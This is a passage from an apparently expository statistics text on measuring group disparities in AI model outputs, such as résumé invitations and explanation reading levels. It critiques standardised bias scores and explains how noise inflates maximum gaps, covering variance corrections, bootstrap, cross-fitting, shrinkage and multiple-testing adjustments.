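To find the lower limit of MAB, let S be the sum of the positive scores. The negative scores must add up to −S, so MAB is 2S/K. The squares of positive numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum, so the squares of the positive scores add up to at most S², and so do the squares of the negative scores. The squares of all the scores add up to K, so K ≤ 2S². Therefore S is at least √(K/2), and MAB is at least √(2/K).

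Let a be the highest score and −b the lowest, so that MDB is a + b. The squares of all the scores sum to K, so a² + b² is at most K. Since a² + b² is also at least (a + b)²/2, MDB is at most √(2K). Every score Z lies between −b and a, so the product (a − Z)(Z + b) is never negative. Its average over the groups is ab − 1, so ab is at least 1. Since (a + b)² is at least 4ab, MDB is at least 2.

MAB is lowest and MDB is highest when one group is above the mean, one is equally far below it, and all the others are exactly on it. MAB reaches its maximum of 1 and MDB its minimum of 2 when half the groups share one value and the other half share another. An odd number of groups cannot split evenly, so its highest MAB is slightly below 1 and its lowest MDB is slightly above 2.

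| Number of groups | Possible MAB | Possible MDB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.82 to 0.94 | 2.12 to 2.45 |
| 4 | 0.71 to 1 | 2 to 2.83 |
| 5 | 0.63 to 0.98 | 2.04 to 3.16 |
| 10 | 0.45 to 1 | 2 to 4.47 |

With three groups, the scores depend only on where the middle group lies between the other two. MAB is 0.82 whether low-, middle- and high-income students receive texts at grades 9, 10 and 11 or at grades 10.00, 10.01 and 10.02. If the grades are 9, 11 and 11, MAB rises to 0.94 and MDB falls from 2.45 to 2.12.

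A fair model also scores above zero. If a model treats all groups alike and their averages differ only through chance errors that follow a bell curve, MAB averages 0.90 with three groups, 0.85 with five and 0.82 with ten, while MDB averages 2.3, 2.8 and 3.3. More data would shrink the raw gaps between groups towards zero but would not change the average MAB or MDB.

### The invented audit, standardised

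The table shows both measures for the invented audit. The last two rows use the sample standard deviation, which divides by K − 1 instead of K.

| Measure | Sex (2 groups) | Religion (5 groups) | National origin (10 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum disparity (points) | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Mean absolute deviation (points) | 1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| σ (points) | 1 | 4 | 4.45 |
| MAB | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
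| MDB | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| MAB with K − 1 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| MDB with K − 1 | 1.41 | 2.68 | 3.41 |

According to MAB, the model treats people least equally by sex, where the gap is only 2 points, and most equally by national origin, where the gap is 16 points. This reverses the order of the raw gaps. MDB keeps the raw order, but only by coincidence. If the model had invited 30% of one sex and 70% of the other, MDB for sex would still be 2, the lowest of the three scores.

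Dividing by K − 1 instead of K in the standard deviation multiplies both measures by √((K − 1)/K), which is 0.71 for two groups and 0.95 for ten. This is enough to reverse the order of the MAB scores again. It is easy to make this choice by accident because the Python library NumPy divides by K by default, while pandas divides by K − 1. Weissburg and colleagues specify only "the standard deviation", so the exact limits on their scores are uncertain. The size of the gap cancels out in both versions.

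### What the ranking of attributes means

Weissburg and colleagues compared six attributes with 27 groups in total, so the attributes cannot all have the same number of groups, and the possible range of MAB differs between them. A high MAB shows only that the groups were at fairly similar distances from the mean. It does not establish that the models changed their explanations more for income than for religion or disability. The result for income could still be right, since the raw differences may also have been largest for income.

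The income result is further complicated by the choosing task, where many models gave high-income students easier texts than Weissburg and colleagues had expected. The models did the same for "expert" students, a group the researchers had added for comparison. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about this, it answered that advanced students are best suited to high-level explanations. It may have interpreted "high-level" as a broad overview. MAB counts these deviations the same way as any others.

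The paper's summary charts show scores averaged over datasets and models, which gives an experiment with tiny gaps the same weight as one with large gaps. But the appendix gives each attribute's mean and standard deviation in every experiment, so readers can multiply MDB by the standard deviation to recover the maximum disparity in levels or school grades.

Weissburg and colleagues also conclude that all the frontier models had similar bias. Similar scores are weak evidence for this, because the limits on the score keep even models with very different gaps within the same narrow range.

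### Indian and American students

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) reused both measures in *Language, Caste, and Context*, an audit of explanations for engineering students. They wrote 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States, each combining attributes such as income, gender, disability and type of college. Indian profiles also gave the student's caste and whether they had been schooled in English or in Hindi or a regional language. Four models chose and wrote explanations of maths problems for these students, and wrote explanations of problems from India's engineering entrance exam.

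Income had the most consistent effect. It produced 34 significant differences between pairs of groups, more than any other attribute, even though its three groups make only 3 pairs per test, compared with 10 for the five American college types. Most differences by caste and race were not significant.

Gupta and colleagues report that students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's elite engineering colleges, received explanations that were about 2.6 grade levels simpler if they were schooled in Hindi or a regional language than if they were schooled in English. Across all Indian profiles, the average for Hindi or regional schooling was never more than 0.4 grade levels from the mean. The 2.6-level gap probably describes particular combinations of attributes at the extremes, so it should not be taken as the typical effect of the language of schooling.

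The paper defines MAB and MDB with the standardised formulas, but the values in its main results table do not match those formulas. The values listed as MDB are all below 1.1 in absolute value, whereas the formula cannot give an MDB below 2, or below 1.41 if it uses the sample standard deviation. The text also describes these values in grade levels, even though standardised scores have no units.

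The values in the table are raw deviations from the mean, which makes each one a maximum average bias. One result shows this. When GPT-4o-mini explained entrance exam problems to American students, the average grade level was 11.33 for able-bodied students and 10.57 for disabled ones. The gap is 0.76, so each group is 0.38 from the mean. The table gives 0.38 for MAB and −0.38 for MDB, while the formulas would give 1 and 2.

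This mislabelling makes the table more useful, because it preserves the size of the differences. The figures below are each model's maximum average bias, in grade levels, when writing explanations of maths problems for American students. The last row shows the range within which the same results would have fallen under MAB.

| Model | College type (5 groups) | Income (3 groups) | Disability (2 groups) |
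|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Possible MAB | 0.63 to 0.98 | 0.82 to 0.94 | 1 |

Qwen responded to the type of college eight times as strongly as GPT-OSS did. For disability, all four models would have had an MAB of exactly 1, although their raw deviations ranged from 0.05 to 0.32 and GPT-OSS wrote more complex explanations for disabled students than for able-bodied ones. Each group consisted of different profiles, so some of the smaller differences may be due to other attributes of those profiles.

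Gupta and colleagues also tested each attribute separately and report that their MAB and MDB values match those of Weissburg and colleagues. If they used the standardised formulas for these tests, the limits on the scores make a rough match likely however the models behaved. Finding that the same groups receive simpler texts in both audits, with similar gaps in grade levels, would be better evidence of replication.

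They interpret a low MAB with a high MDB as a sign that a small cluster of profiles bears most of the harm. A single disadvantaged group does produce this pattern. With one outlier among ten groups, MAB is 0.6 and MDB is 3.3. But the scores are the same if the outlier is treated unusually well, or if the gap is too small to matter.

### Measures that keep the size of the gap

The simplest alternative is to report the gap in its original units. To compare tasks with different scales, an auditor can divide the gap by the length of the scale, which doesn't depend on how the model treats the groups. A gap of half a level is 25% of a scale from 1 to 3 and 12.5% of a scale from 1 to 5.

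Grade levels have no such fixed length, but an auditor can compare the gap with a difference readers understand. When Weissburg and colleagues asked models to write for different audiences, the explanations averaged about grade 10 for a teenager and 13 for a college student. The gap of 0.76 grades between able-bodied and disabled students is about a quarter of that three-grade difference. The comparison is rough because the two audits used different prompts and models.

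Another option is Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two group averages by the spread of individual answers within the groups:

$$d = \frac{Y_1 - Y_2}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1 - 1)s_1^2 + (n_2 - 1)s_2^2}{n_1 + n_2 - 2}}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the individual answers in each group, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of answers. Unlike σ, the divisor s does not shrink when the group averages move closer together. If the gap halves and the individual answers stay as spread out as before, d also halves.

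Gupta and colleagues report a d of 0.38 for the gap of 0.76 grades, so individual explanations must have had a standard deviation of about 2 grades. If the grades follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen explanation for an able-bodied student is more complex than one for a disabled student about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

In the invented audit, individual decisions are either yes or no, and their standard deviation is about 50 points. The d between the highest and lowest groups is 0.04 for sex, 0.24 for religion and 0.32 for national origin. The three attributes rank in the same order as they do by raw gap, and the value for sex is close to zero, as it should be for a gap of 2 points.

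The meaning of d depends on which answers are used to calculate the spread. In the audit by Gupta and colleagues, the answers within a group vary because the problems and the students' other attributes vary. Guey and colleagues computed d separately for each model, emergency scenario and language, so the answers varied only between repeated runs of the same prompt. A d of 0.38 in one audit is therefore not comparable with a d of 0.38 in the other. If a model always gave one version of a call priority 3 and the other priority 4, the spread would be zero and d would be undefined, even though the gap is a full level. Auditors who report d should also report the raw gap and explain what varied between the answers.

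## Why the largest observed gap overstates the true gap

Suppose a model invites exactly half of all applicants, whatever their sex. An audit with 100 different résumés for each sex will rarely find exactly 50% for both. One audit might find 53% for men and 48% for women, and the next 46% for men and 51% for women. Over many audits, these errors cancel and the average rate for each sex approaches 50%. The errors in the maximum disparity do not cancel, because it is the higher rate minus the lower one and so is never negative. The gap is 5 points in both audits, and the average gap over many audits stays above the true gap of zero.

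If two independent group averages have the same standard error (SE), their difference has a standard error of √2 × SE. A quantity that follows a bell curve lies on average about 0.80 standard deviations from its centre, so when the true averages are equal, the observed gap averages 0.80 × √2 × SE, or 1.13 × SE. If SE is 5 points, the average gap is 5.6 points.

### How the chance gap grows with the number of groups

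Adding a group to an attribute can widen the distance between the highest and lowest averages or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it. If K groups have the same true average and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected maximum disparity is

$$d_K \times \text{SE}, \qquad d_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1 - \Phi(x)^K - (1-\Phi(x))^K\right]dx,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value is below x. A point x lies outside the range of the K values only if all of them are below it, which has probability Φ(x)^K, or all of them are above it, which has probability (1 − Φ(x))^K. The bracket is therefore the probability that x lies inside the range, and adding it up over every x gives the average length of the range.

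SAS's documentation page *D2 Function* gives this integral and cites a 1925 paper by Tippett. Factories use the constant in control charts, which monitor production processes for drift. Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* tabulates the constant, and Wardell's *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) gives close approximations for up to 1,000 values.

| Number of groups | Constant | Expected gap with a standard error of 5 points |
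|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 18.7 |

The invented audit found maximum gaps of 12 points for religion and 16 for national origin. A model that treated all groups alike would produce maximum gaps of 11.6 and 15.4 points on average. The other measures are also close to or below what chance would produce.

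| Measure | Sex: observed | Sex: by chance | Religion: observed | Religion: by chance | Origin: observed | Origin: by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum disparity (points) | 2 | 5.6 | 12 | 11.6 | 16 | 15.4 |
| Maximum average bias (points) | 1 | 2.8 | 6 | 6.8 | 8 | 8.9 |
| Mean absolute deviation (points) | 1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Variance across groups (squared points) | 2 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 25 |
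| Lowest-to-highest ratio | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The chance values are averages over many imagined audits. The maximum disparity in a single audit of a fair model typically differs from its chance value by about 4 points, so the 2-point difference for sex is not surprising either. These results don't prove that the invented model is fair, because a model with moderate true gaps could also have produced these averages.

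The maximum disparity keeps growing as groups are added, even if each new group has 100 résumés, but the mean absolute deviation soon levels off. Chance alone produces an average deviation of 2.8 points with two groups and 3.8 with ten, and this average never exceeds 4.0 with any number of groups. This is another reason to report an average alongside a maximum.

Sampling error also tends to make the lowest-to-highest ratio too low. The ratio cannot exceed 1, so if the true ratio is 1, any error lowers it. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (Rajkumar, 2022), a LinkedIn paper about this ratio, shows that when the groups are equal, the ratio's errors stay one-sided and skewed even in very large samples. If a model gives applicants from five groups the same 50% chance of an invitation, and an audit uses 100 résumés per group, the ratio averages about 0.79. About half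 of such audits would flag at least one group under the four-fifths rule, even though the model treats the groups equally.

The ratio would be lower for a more selective employer. If the model invites 10% of every group instead of 50%, the standard error falls from 5 points to 3, but that is 30% of the invitation rate, up from 10%. The ratio for five identical groups then averages about 0.5.

### Smaller groups and larger gaps

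Small groups increase the gap expected by chance because their averages have larger standard errors. If the audit by sex had 100 résumés for men and 25 for women, the standard errors would be 5 and 10 points. The expected gap would then be 8.9 points even if the model treated both groups equally, more than the 8.5 points expected for three groups of 100.

Many audits have both problems, because the total number of items is fixed and dividing them into more groups leaves fewer in each. The Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) summarises a 2022 talk in which Kristian Lum said that noise alone makes the measured disparity rise with the number of groups. The paper by Lum and colleagues adds the qualification that the overestimate can be larger for an attribute with few groups, some of them tiny, than for one with many groups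 of equal size.

Overestimation usually shrinks as the true gap grows. With two groups, let δ be the true gap and τ the standard error of the difference. The average observed gap is

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-\delta^2/(2\tau^2)} + \delta\left[1 - 2\Phi\left(-\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right)\right].$$

With 100 résumés per group, τ is about 7 points, and the formula gives the following values.

| True gap (points) | Average observed gap (points) | Overestimation (points) |
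|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | less than 0.1 |

The overestimation comes from audits in which chance puts the wrong group ahead. When the true gap is 20 points, this almost never happens, so the errors above and below the true gap cancel out. The observed gap is too large only on average. If the true gap were 10 points, about half of all audits would still report a smaller one.

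Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found the same pattern in simulated experiments in which a company tests two versions of a product and adopts the one that scores better. Part of the winner's lead is usually luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. The winner's result was overestimated most with small samples, noisy outcomes and nearly equal versions. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, also notes that this kind of error is largest when the groups are equal.

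With many groups, however, a large true gap removes the overestimation only if the highest and lowest groups also differ clearly from the groups ranked next to them. For example, a hypothetical model A invites 50% of applicants in nine groups and 30% in the tenth. In an audit with 100 résumés per group, the tenth group will almost always have the lowest measured rate, and that rate will be correct on average. But the highest measured rate will belong to whichever of the nine equal groups was luckiest, and it will be about 7.4 points too high on average. The audit would therefore report an average gap of about 27 points instead of 20.

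Model B has five groups with a true rate of 40% and five with a true rate of 60%. Chance tends to push the lowest observed rate below 40% and the highest above 60%, so the average reported gap is about 31 points. An audit could therefore rank model B as less fair by maximum disparity, although the true gap is 20 points for both models.

### Why other measures overstate disparity too

Noise also inflates the mean absolute deviation, even though this measure doesn't pick out the extreme groups. Suppose a group's true average is 2 points above the mean, and chance shifts the observed difference up or down by 4 points with equal probability. The auditor finds either +6 or −2. These average to the correct value of 2, but their absolute values average to 4, because a difference that noise pushes below zero is counted as positive.

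This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex functions, meaning functions whose graph never curves downward. The average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Let $\mu_k$ be the true average of group k and $\bar{\mu}$ the mean of the true averages. Because the absolute value is convex, Lum and colleagues could apply the inequality to each group:

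$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_k |Y_k-\bar{Y}|\right] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{E}|Y_k-\bar{Y}| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |\mu_k-\bar{\mu}|.$$

The right-hand side is the true mean absolute deviation. The largest of several convex functions is also convex, so the same argument covers the maximum average bias and the maximum disparity. The argument gives only the direction of the error, though, and its size depends on the unknown true averages.

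For the variance across groups, Lum and colleagues could calculate the overestimation exactly. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard error of group k. The expected value of $Y_k^2$ is $\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2$, because noise adds its own variance to the square. If the groups' errors are independent, the expected value of $\bar{Y}^2$ is $\bar{\mu}^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k\sigma_k^2$. The sum of squared differences from the mean equals $\sum_k Y_k^2 - K\bar{Y}^2$, so its expected value is

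$$\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar{\mu})^2 + \sum_k\sigma_k^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2 = \sum_k(\mu_k-\bar{\mu})^2 + \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2.$$

Dividing by K − 1 gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2.$$

The overestimation equals the average of the groups' squared standard errors. It does not depend on the true averages, and when all groups have the same standard error, it does not depend on the number of groups either. In the invented audit, it is about 25 squared points for each attribute.

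The formula needs an adjustment when an audit shows the same items under every group marker, as many do. A strong résumé then raises all the group averages together, so this shared error does not widen the gaps between groups. The overestimation becomes the mean squared standard error minus the average covariance between the groups' errors, and an auditor who used the formula for independent groups would subtract too much. For example, if a model ignores the marker and always gives the same answer to the same résumé, the group averages are identical and there is no overestimation.

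### A simulation with 5,000 people

Lum and colleagues also measured the overestimation by simulation. They split 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups. The outcome was whether a model classified each person correctly. They spaced the groups' true accuracies evenly between a lower limit and 90%. They repeated the simulation with several lower limits, including 90%, which makes all the true accuracies equal. For each setting, they drew 1,000 random datasets and compared the average measured disparity with the true one.

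Every measure tested overstated the disparity, including the maximum disparity, the ratio, the maximum average bias, the mean absolute deviation and the variance. The overestimation grew with the number of groups, partly because the groups became smaller. Dividing 5,000 people into five groups puts 1,000 in each, but dividing them into 150 groups puts about 33 in each. If the true accuracy is 90% in every group, the expected maximum disparity rises from about 2 percentage points with five groups to about 26 with 150.

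Overstated gaps can make comparisons between attributes misleading. Lum and colleagues give the example of a model audited by age, with 15 groups, and by language, with 40. If 5,000 people are spread evenly over the groups and the model is 90% accurate for every group, the expected observed gap is about 6 percentage points by age and 12 by language. A developer might then spend effort on language, or accept lower accuracy for everyone, to reduce a disparity that does not exist.

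### Correcting the variance

Because the overestimation of the variance is known, an auditor can subtract it:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \max\left(0,\; \text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\hat{\sigma}_k^2\right),$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is the estimated standard error of group k. Lum and colleagues trace the method to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. Researchers who combine medical or social studies use it to estimate how much the true effects vary between studies.

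In the invented audit, the observed variances are 2, 20 and 22 squared points, and subtracting about 25 from each gives a negative number. The corrected variance is therefore set to zero for sex, religion and national origin. By this measure, the audit provides no evidence that the model treats the groups within any attribute differently.

Replacing negative corrected variances with zero makes sense because a true variance cannot be negative, but it makes the estimates slightly too high on average. If the true variance is zero, for example, the replacement removes the negative errors that would have offset the positive ones. An auditor averaging corrected variances over many models should therefore keep the negative values.

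Lum and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data for 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and the true accuracy was either 80% for all groups or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. In all four combinations, the corrected estimates without truncation centred on the true variance, as they should, while the uncorrected estimates were too high. With 50 people per group and equal accuracy, the expected uncorrected variance corresponds to a standard deviation across groups of about 5.7 percentage points, although the true value is zero.

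### Why a bootstrap adds the noise again

Auditors still need to estimate the uncertainty in a corrected variance, and many would use a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the audit by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For a group with 100 résumés, the auditor draws 100 outcomes from the original 100 with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The auditor does this for every group, recalculates the corrected variance, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

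The observed group averages already contain noise, and the bootstrap uses them as the true averages and adds a second round. For religion in the invented audit, the observed variance is 20 squared points. Resampling adds about 25, so the bootstrap samples have an average variance of about 45. Subtracting 25 once from each sample's variance removes only the noise that the bootstrap added, so the average returns to about 20, the original, uncorrected value.

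Lum and colleagues therefore derived a double correction. If the true share is μ and the group has n items, the variance of a bootstrapped group average is

$$\frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{n} - \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n^2}.$$

This is almost exactly twice the variance of the original average. The auditor estimates it from each bootstrap sample, averages it over the groups, and subtracts the result. For religion, the auditor subtracts about 49 from an average of about 45, which again leaves no evidence of a disparity.

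The table shows how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulated datasets. A reliable method should score close to 95%.

| Group sizes | True accuracy | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

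When the model treated the groups equally, the true variance was zero and the uncorrected intervals never included it, so an auditor who relied on them would always have concluded that the model treated the groups differently. The double-corrected intervals included zero slightly more than 95% of the time, which is expected because an interval can miss zero only by being too high.

The same doubling of variance affects maxima. If five groups are identical, the largest gap in the bootstrap samples averages about 16 points, which is √2 times the 11.6-point gap expected by chance. Berman and colleagues add that the ordinary bootstrap is unreliable for a maximum when the leading groups are tied, no matter how much data there is.

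Lum and colleagues also show that the choice of method can change the conclusion on real data. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult income dataset, which contains 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They kept 30% of the data for testing. White people made up 86% of this test set, and the smallest of five racial groups made up 0.9%, or about 130 people. The oldest of eight age groups, from 85 to 95, made up 0.1%, or about 15 people.

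One outcome was the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified. Only high earners count towards it, so the groups were even smaller. The uncorrected intervals for the variance of this rate excluded zero for both race and age, which suggests clear disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The smallest groups contained too few people to tell whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

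### What a corrected variance leaves open

Many similar groups can dilute the variance, just as they dilute the mean absolute deviation. If 98 of 100 groups were exactly at the mean, one were 14 points above it, and one were 14 points below it, the true standard deviation would be only about 2 points.

Like the other summary measures, the corrected variance does not identify the worst-treated group, and the observed ranking is a poor guide to which group that is. For ten groups with standard errors of 5 points, intervals must extend about 14 points on either side of each observed average to give 95% confidence that all of them contain the true averages. In the invented audit, the interval runs from 28% to 56% for the national origin group with the lowest observed average and from 44% to 72% for the group with the highest. These intervals overlap, so the group with the highest observed average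 could still have the lowest true average.

### Corrections for a maximum

The chance gap is better used as a benchmark printed beside the observed maximum disparity than as a correction subtracted from it. Subtraction works for the variance, but the chance gap equals the overestimation only when the groups are equal. If two groups truly differ by 20 points, an audit with 100 résumés per group finds about 20 on average, and subtracting the chance gap of 5.6 would leave only about 14. For religion, subtraction would leave 12 − 11.6 = 0.4 points, which may likewise be too small.

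No formula can remove the problem completely. Van Hasselt explains that statisticians have proved that, for normal distributions and many others, no estimator of the highest true average is right on average in every case. The true maximum has a kink where two groups are tied, because a different group becomes the highest there. Any reasonable estimate changes smoothly with the data, so it cannot follow the kink exactly. Each correction therefore works better in some situations than in others.

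#### Using the right benchmark

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe an error in their earlier draft. They gave models the same profile under six names, one for each combination of three races and two sexes, and compared the range of the six scores with the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity. But when values are drawn from the same bell curve, the range of six is on average 2.25 times as large as the difference between two, so chance explained almost all of the apparent disparity.

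Their corrected benchmark is the range of six values drawn from the variation between repeated runs. Across the combinations of model, task and prompt they tested, the median ratio of the observed range to this benchmark was 0.88. Among the combinations where they could estimate the noise usefully, the ratio was clearly above 1 in only two, and they considered the noise estimates for those two too unstable to rely on.

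Their measure takes the range separately for each profile and then averages the ranges, so testing more profiles does not reduce the overestimation. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average range over six groups with no true differences is about 5 points, whether the audit uses ten profiles or ten thousand. By contrast, a maximum disparity computed from group averages approaches the true gap as the number of profiles grows.

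Counting disagreements causes the same inflation. Suppose a model approves a profile at random 10% of the time, regardless of the name. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. The disagreement rate between two runs is therefore too low a benchmark for an audit that counts any disagreement among six groups.

#### Choosing the groups on separate data

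The largest observed gap overstates the true gap because the auditor uses the same data to pick the extreme groups and to measure how far apart they are. Rajkumar suggests cross-fitting, which separates these steps. The auditor splits the data into several parts, uses all but one to find the highest and lowest groups, and measures the gap between those two groups on the part left out. The auditor repeats this with each part left out in turn and averages the results. If the groups are truly equal, the measured gap is zero on average, because chance errors in one part of the data are independent of those in the others.

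When the groups do differ, this method understates the gap, because the auditor sometimes picks the wrong groups. Suppose two groups with 100 résumés each have a true gap of 10 points, and the auditor chooses the groups on half the data and measures the gap on the other half. Chance puts the wrong group ahead about 16% of the time, and the measured gap then averages −10 points instead of 10. The overall average is 6.8 points, further from the truth than the uncorrected measure's average of 10.5. Choosing the groups on nine tenths of the data raises the average to 8.2 points, which is still less accurate than the uncorrected measure. Van Hasselt proves that such cases exist for every variant of the method he considers.

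Cross-fitting is therefore most useful for checking whether selection could have produced an apparently large gap. Berman and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion when they compared nine types of correction. Cross-fitting had the smallest average error when the options were equal or nearly so, while leaving the estimate uncorrected was best when one option was far ahead.

#### Shrinking the group averages

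An auditor can also pull each group average towards the overall mean before taking the maximum. Berman and colleagues use the formula

$$\hat{v}_k = \alpha_k Y_k + (1-\alpha_k)\bar{Y}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\hat{\sigma}_\mu^2}{\hat{\sigma}_\mu^2 + \hat{\sigma}_k^2},$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_\mu^2$ is the estimated true variance across groups. This is the same quantity as the corrected variance of Lum and colleagues, so their correction does help with maxima indirectly. In the invented audit it is zero, which makes every $\alpha_k$ zero and moves every group to 50%. The estimated maximum disparity is then zero for all three attributes.

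If the auditor had found the same averages with 1,000 résumés per group, the mean squared standard error would be only 2.5. For religion, the corrected variance would be 17.5 and α would be 17.5/20 = 0.875, so the maximum disparity would shrink from 12 to 10.5 points. For national origin, it would shrink from 16 to about 14.

Shrinkage gave the smallest squared errors in simulations that Berman and colleagues matched to data from a commercial testing platform, where many effects were small or absent. Shrinkage is riskier when one group differs sharply from the rest. If an audit with 100 résumés per group found rates of 50% for nine groups and 30% for the tenth, shrinkage would reduce the gap from 20 points to about 8. Yet the tenth group is about four standard errors below the others, a difference that chance rarely produces. Because shrinkage assumes that the groups' true averages form a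 single cluster, it hides outliers like this one, which the largest gap is meant to detect.

#### Intervals for the extreme group

Other methods leave the estimate unchanged and widen its interval to account for the selection. The simplest is to make the intervals wide enough to hold for all groups at once, as in the national origin example. These intervals are valid whichever group comes out highest, but they are wider than necessary when one group is far ahead, because the others had almost no chance of coming out highest.

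In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) developed a "zoom correction" that widens the top group's interval mainly to account for groups with similar averages. The interval is about as wide as the cautious interval when several groups are nearly tied, and it approaches an ordinary interval as the top group's lead grows. The method allows the groups' errors to depend on one another in any way, which suits audits that reuse the same items. It can also produce a set of groups that is likely to contain the one with the highest true average. An auditor could reverse the sign of the outcomes to find the groups that may be worst treated.

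Other researchers calculate the interval conditional on which option won. Berman and colleagues note that these intervals can become infinitely long when the leaders are close, which is where overestimation is greatest. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that deliberately adds randomness to the selection and doesn't assume a particular distribution for the data.

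These intervals are for the true average of one selected group, but a maximum disparity depends on two. To get an interval for the gap itself, an auditor can start from intervals that hold for all groups at once and calculate the smallest and largest maximum disparity compatible with them. In the invented audit, all ten intervals for national origin contain 50%, so the smallest compatible gap is zero.

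## Testing the largest gap among many comparisons

In the invented audit, the model invited 42% of applicants of one national origin and 58% of another. An auditor who tests this pair in the usual way divides the 16-point difference by its standard error of about 7.1 points and gets 2.26. If the two groups had the same true average, a difference of at least 2.26 standard errors would occur in about 2% of audits. This probability, called the p-value, is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the auditor would call the difference statistically significant.

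The 2% applies only to a pair that the auditor chose before seeing the results, but this pair has the widest gap of the 45. The right comparison is with the null distribution of the widest gap, the values it would take by chance if the model treated all ten groups alike. Only 5% of gaps in that distribution exceed about 22 points, but more than 40% exceed 16.

| Attribute | Widest gap (points) | p-value for a pair chosen beforehand | 5% threshold for the widest gap (points) | p-value for the widest gap |
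|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2 groups) | 2 | 0.78 | 13.9 | 0.78 |
| Religion (5 groups) | 12 | 0.09 | 19.3 | 0.44 |
| National origin (10 groups) | 16 | 0.02 | 22.4 | 0.41 |

These thresholds come from Tukey's range test, which assumes that the group averages are independent and normally distributed, with equal standard errors. An auditor who instead compared the widest gap with the ordinary 14-point margin would falsely report a difference in about 29% of audits with five identical groups and 63% of audits with ten.

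### Two error rates and three corrections

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If the tests of the 45 pairs of national origins were independent, each at the 5% level, this rate would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. It is actually 63%, because each group appears in nine pairs, so one group average that is unusually high or low by chance can produce several false positives.

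The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the differences an auditor reports as significant. An auditor who regularly flags 20 groups at a false discovery rate of 10% will wrongly flag about two of them each time. If the model treats all groups alike, every reported difference is false, and the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate.

Suppose an auditor compares six groups with a reference group and obtains the p-values in the table. Without a correction, five of the six comparisons are significant at the 5% level. The table also shows the cut-offs under three common corrections.

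| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.640 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Each test then has at most a 0.83% chance of a false positive, so the chance of any false positive across the six tests is at most 5%, even if the tests are dependent. Only the p-value of 0.004 is below the threshold.

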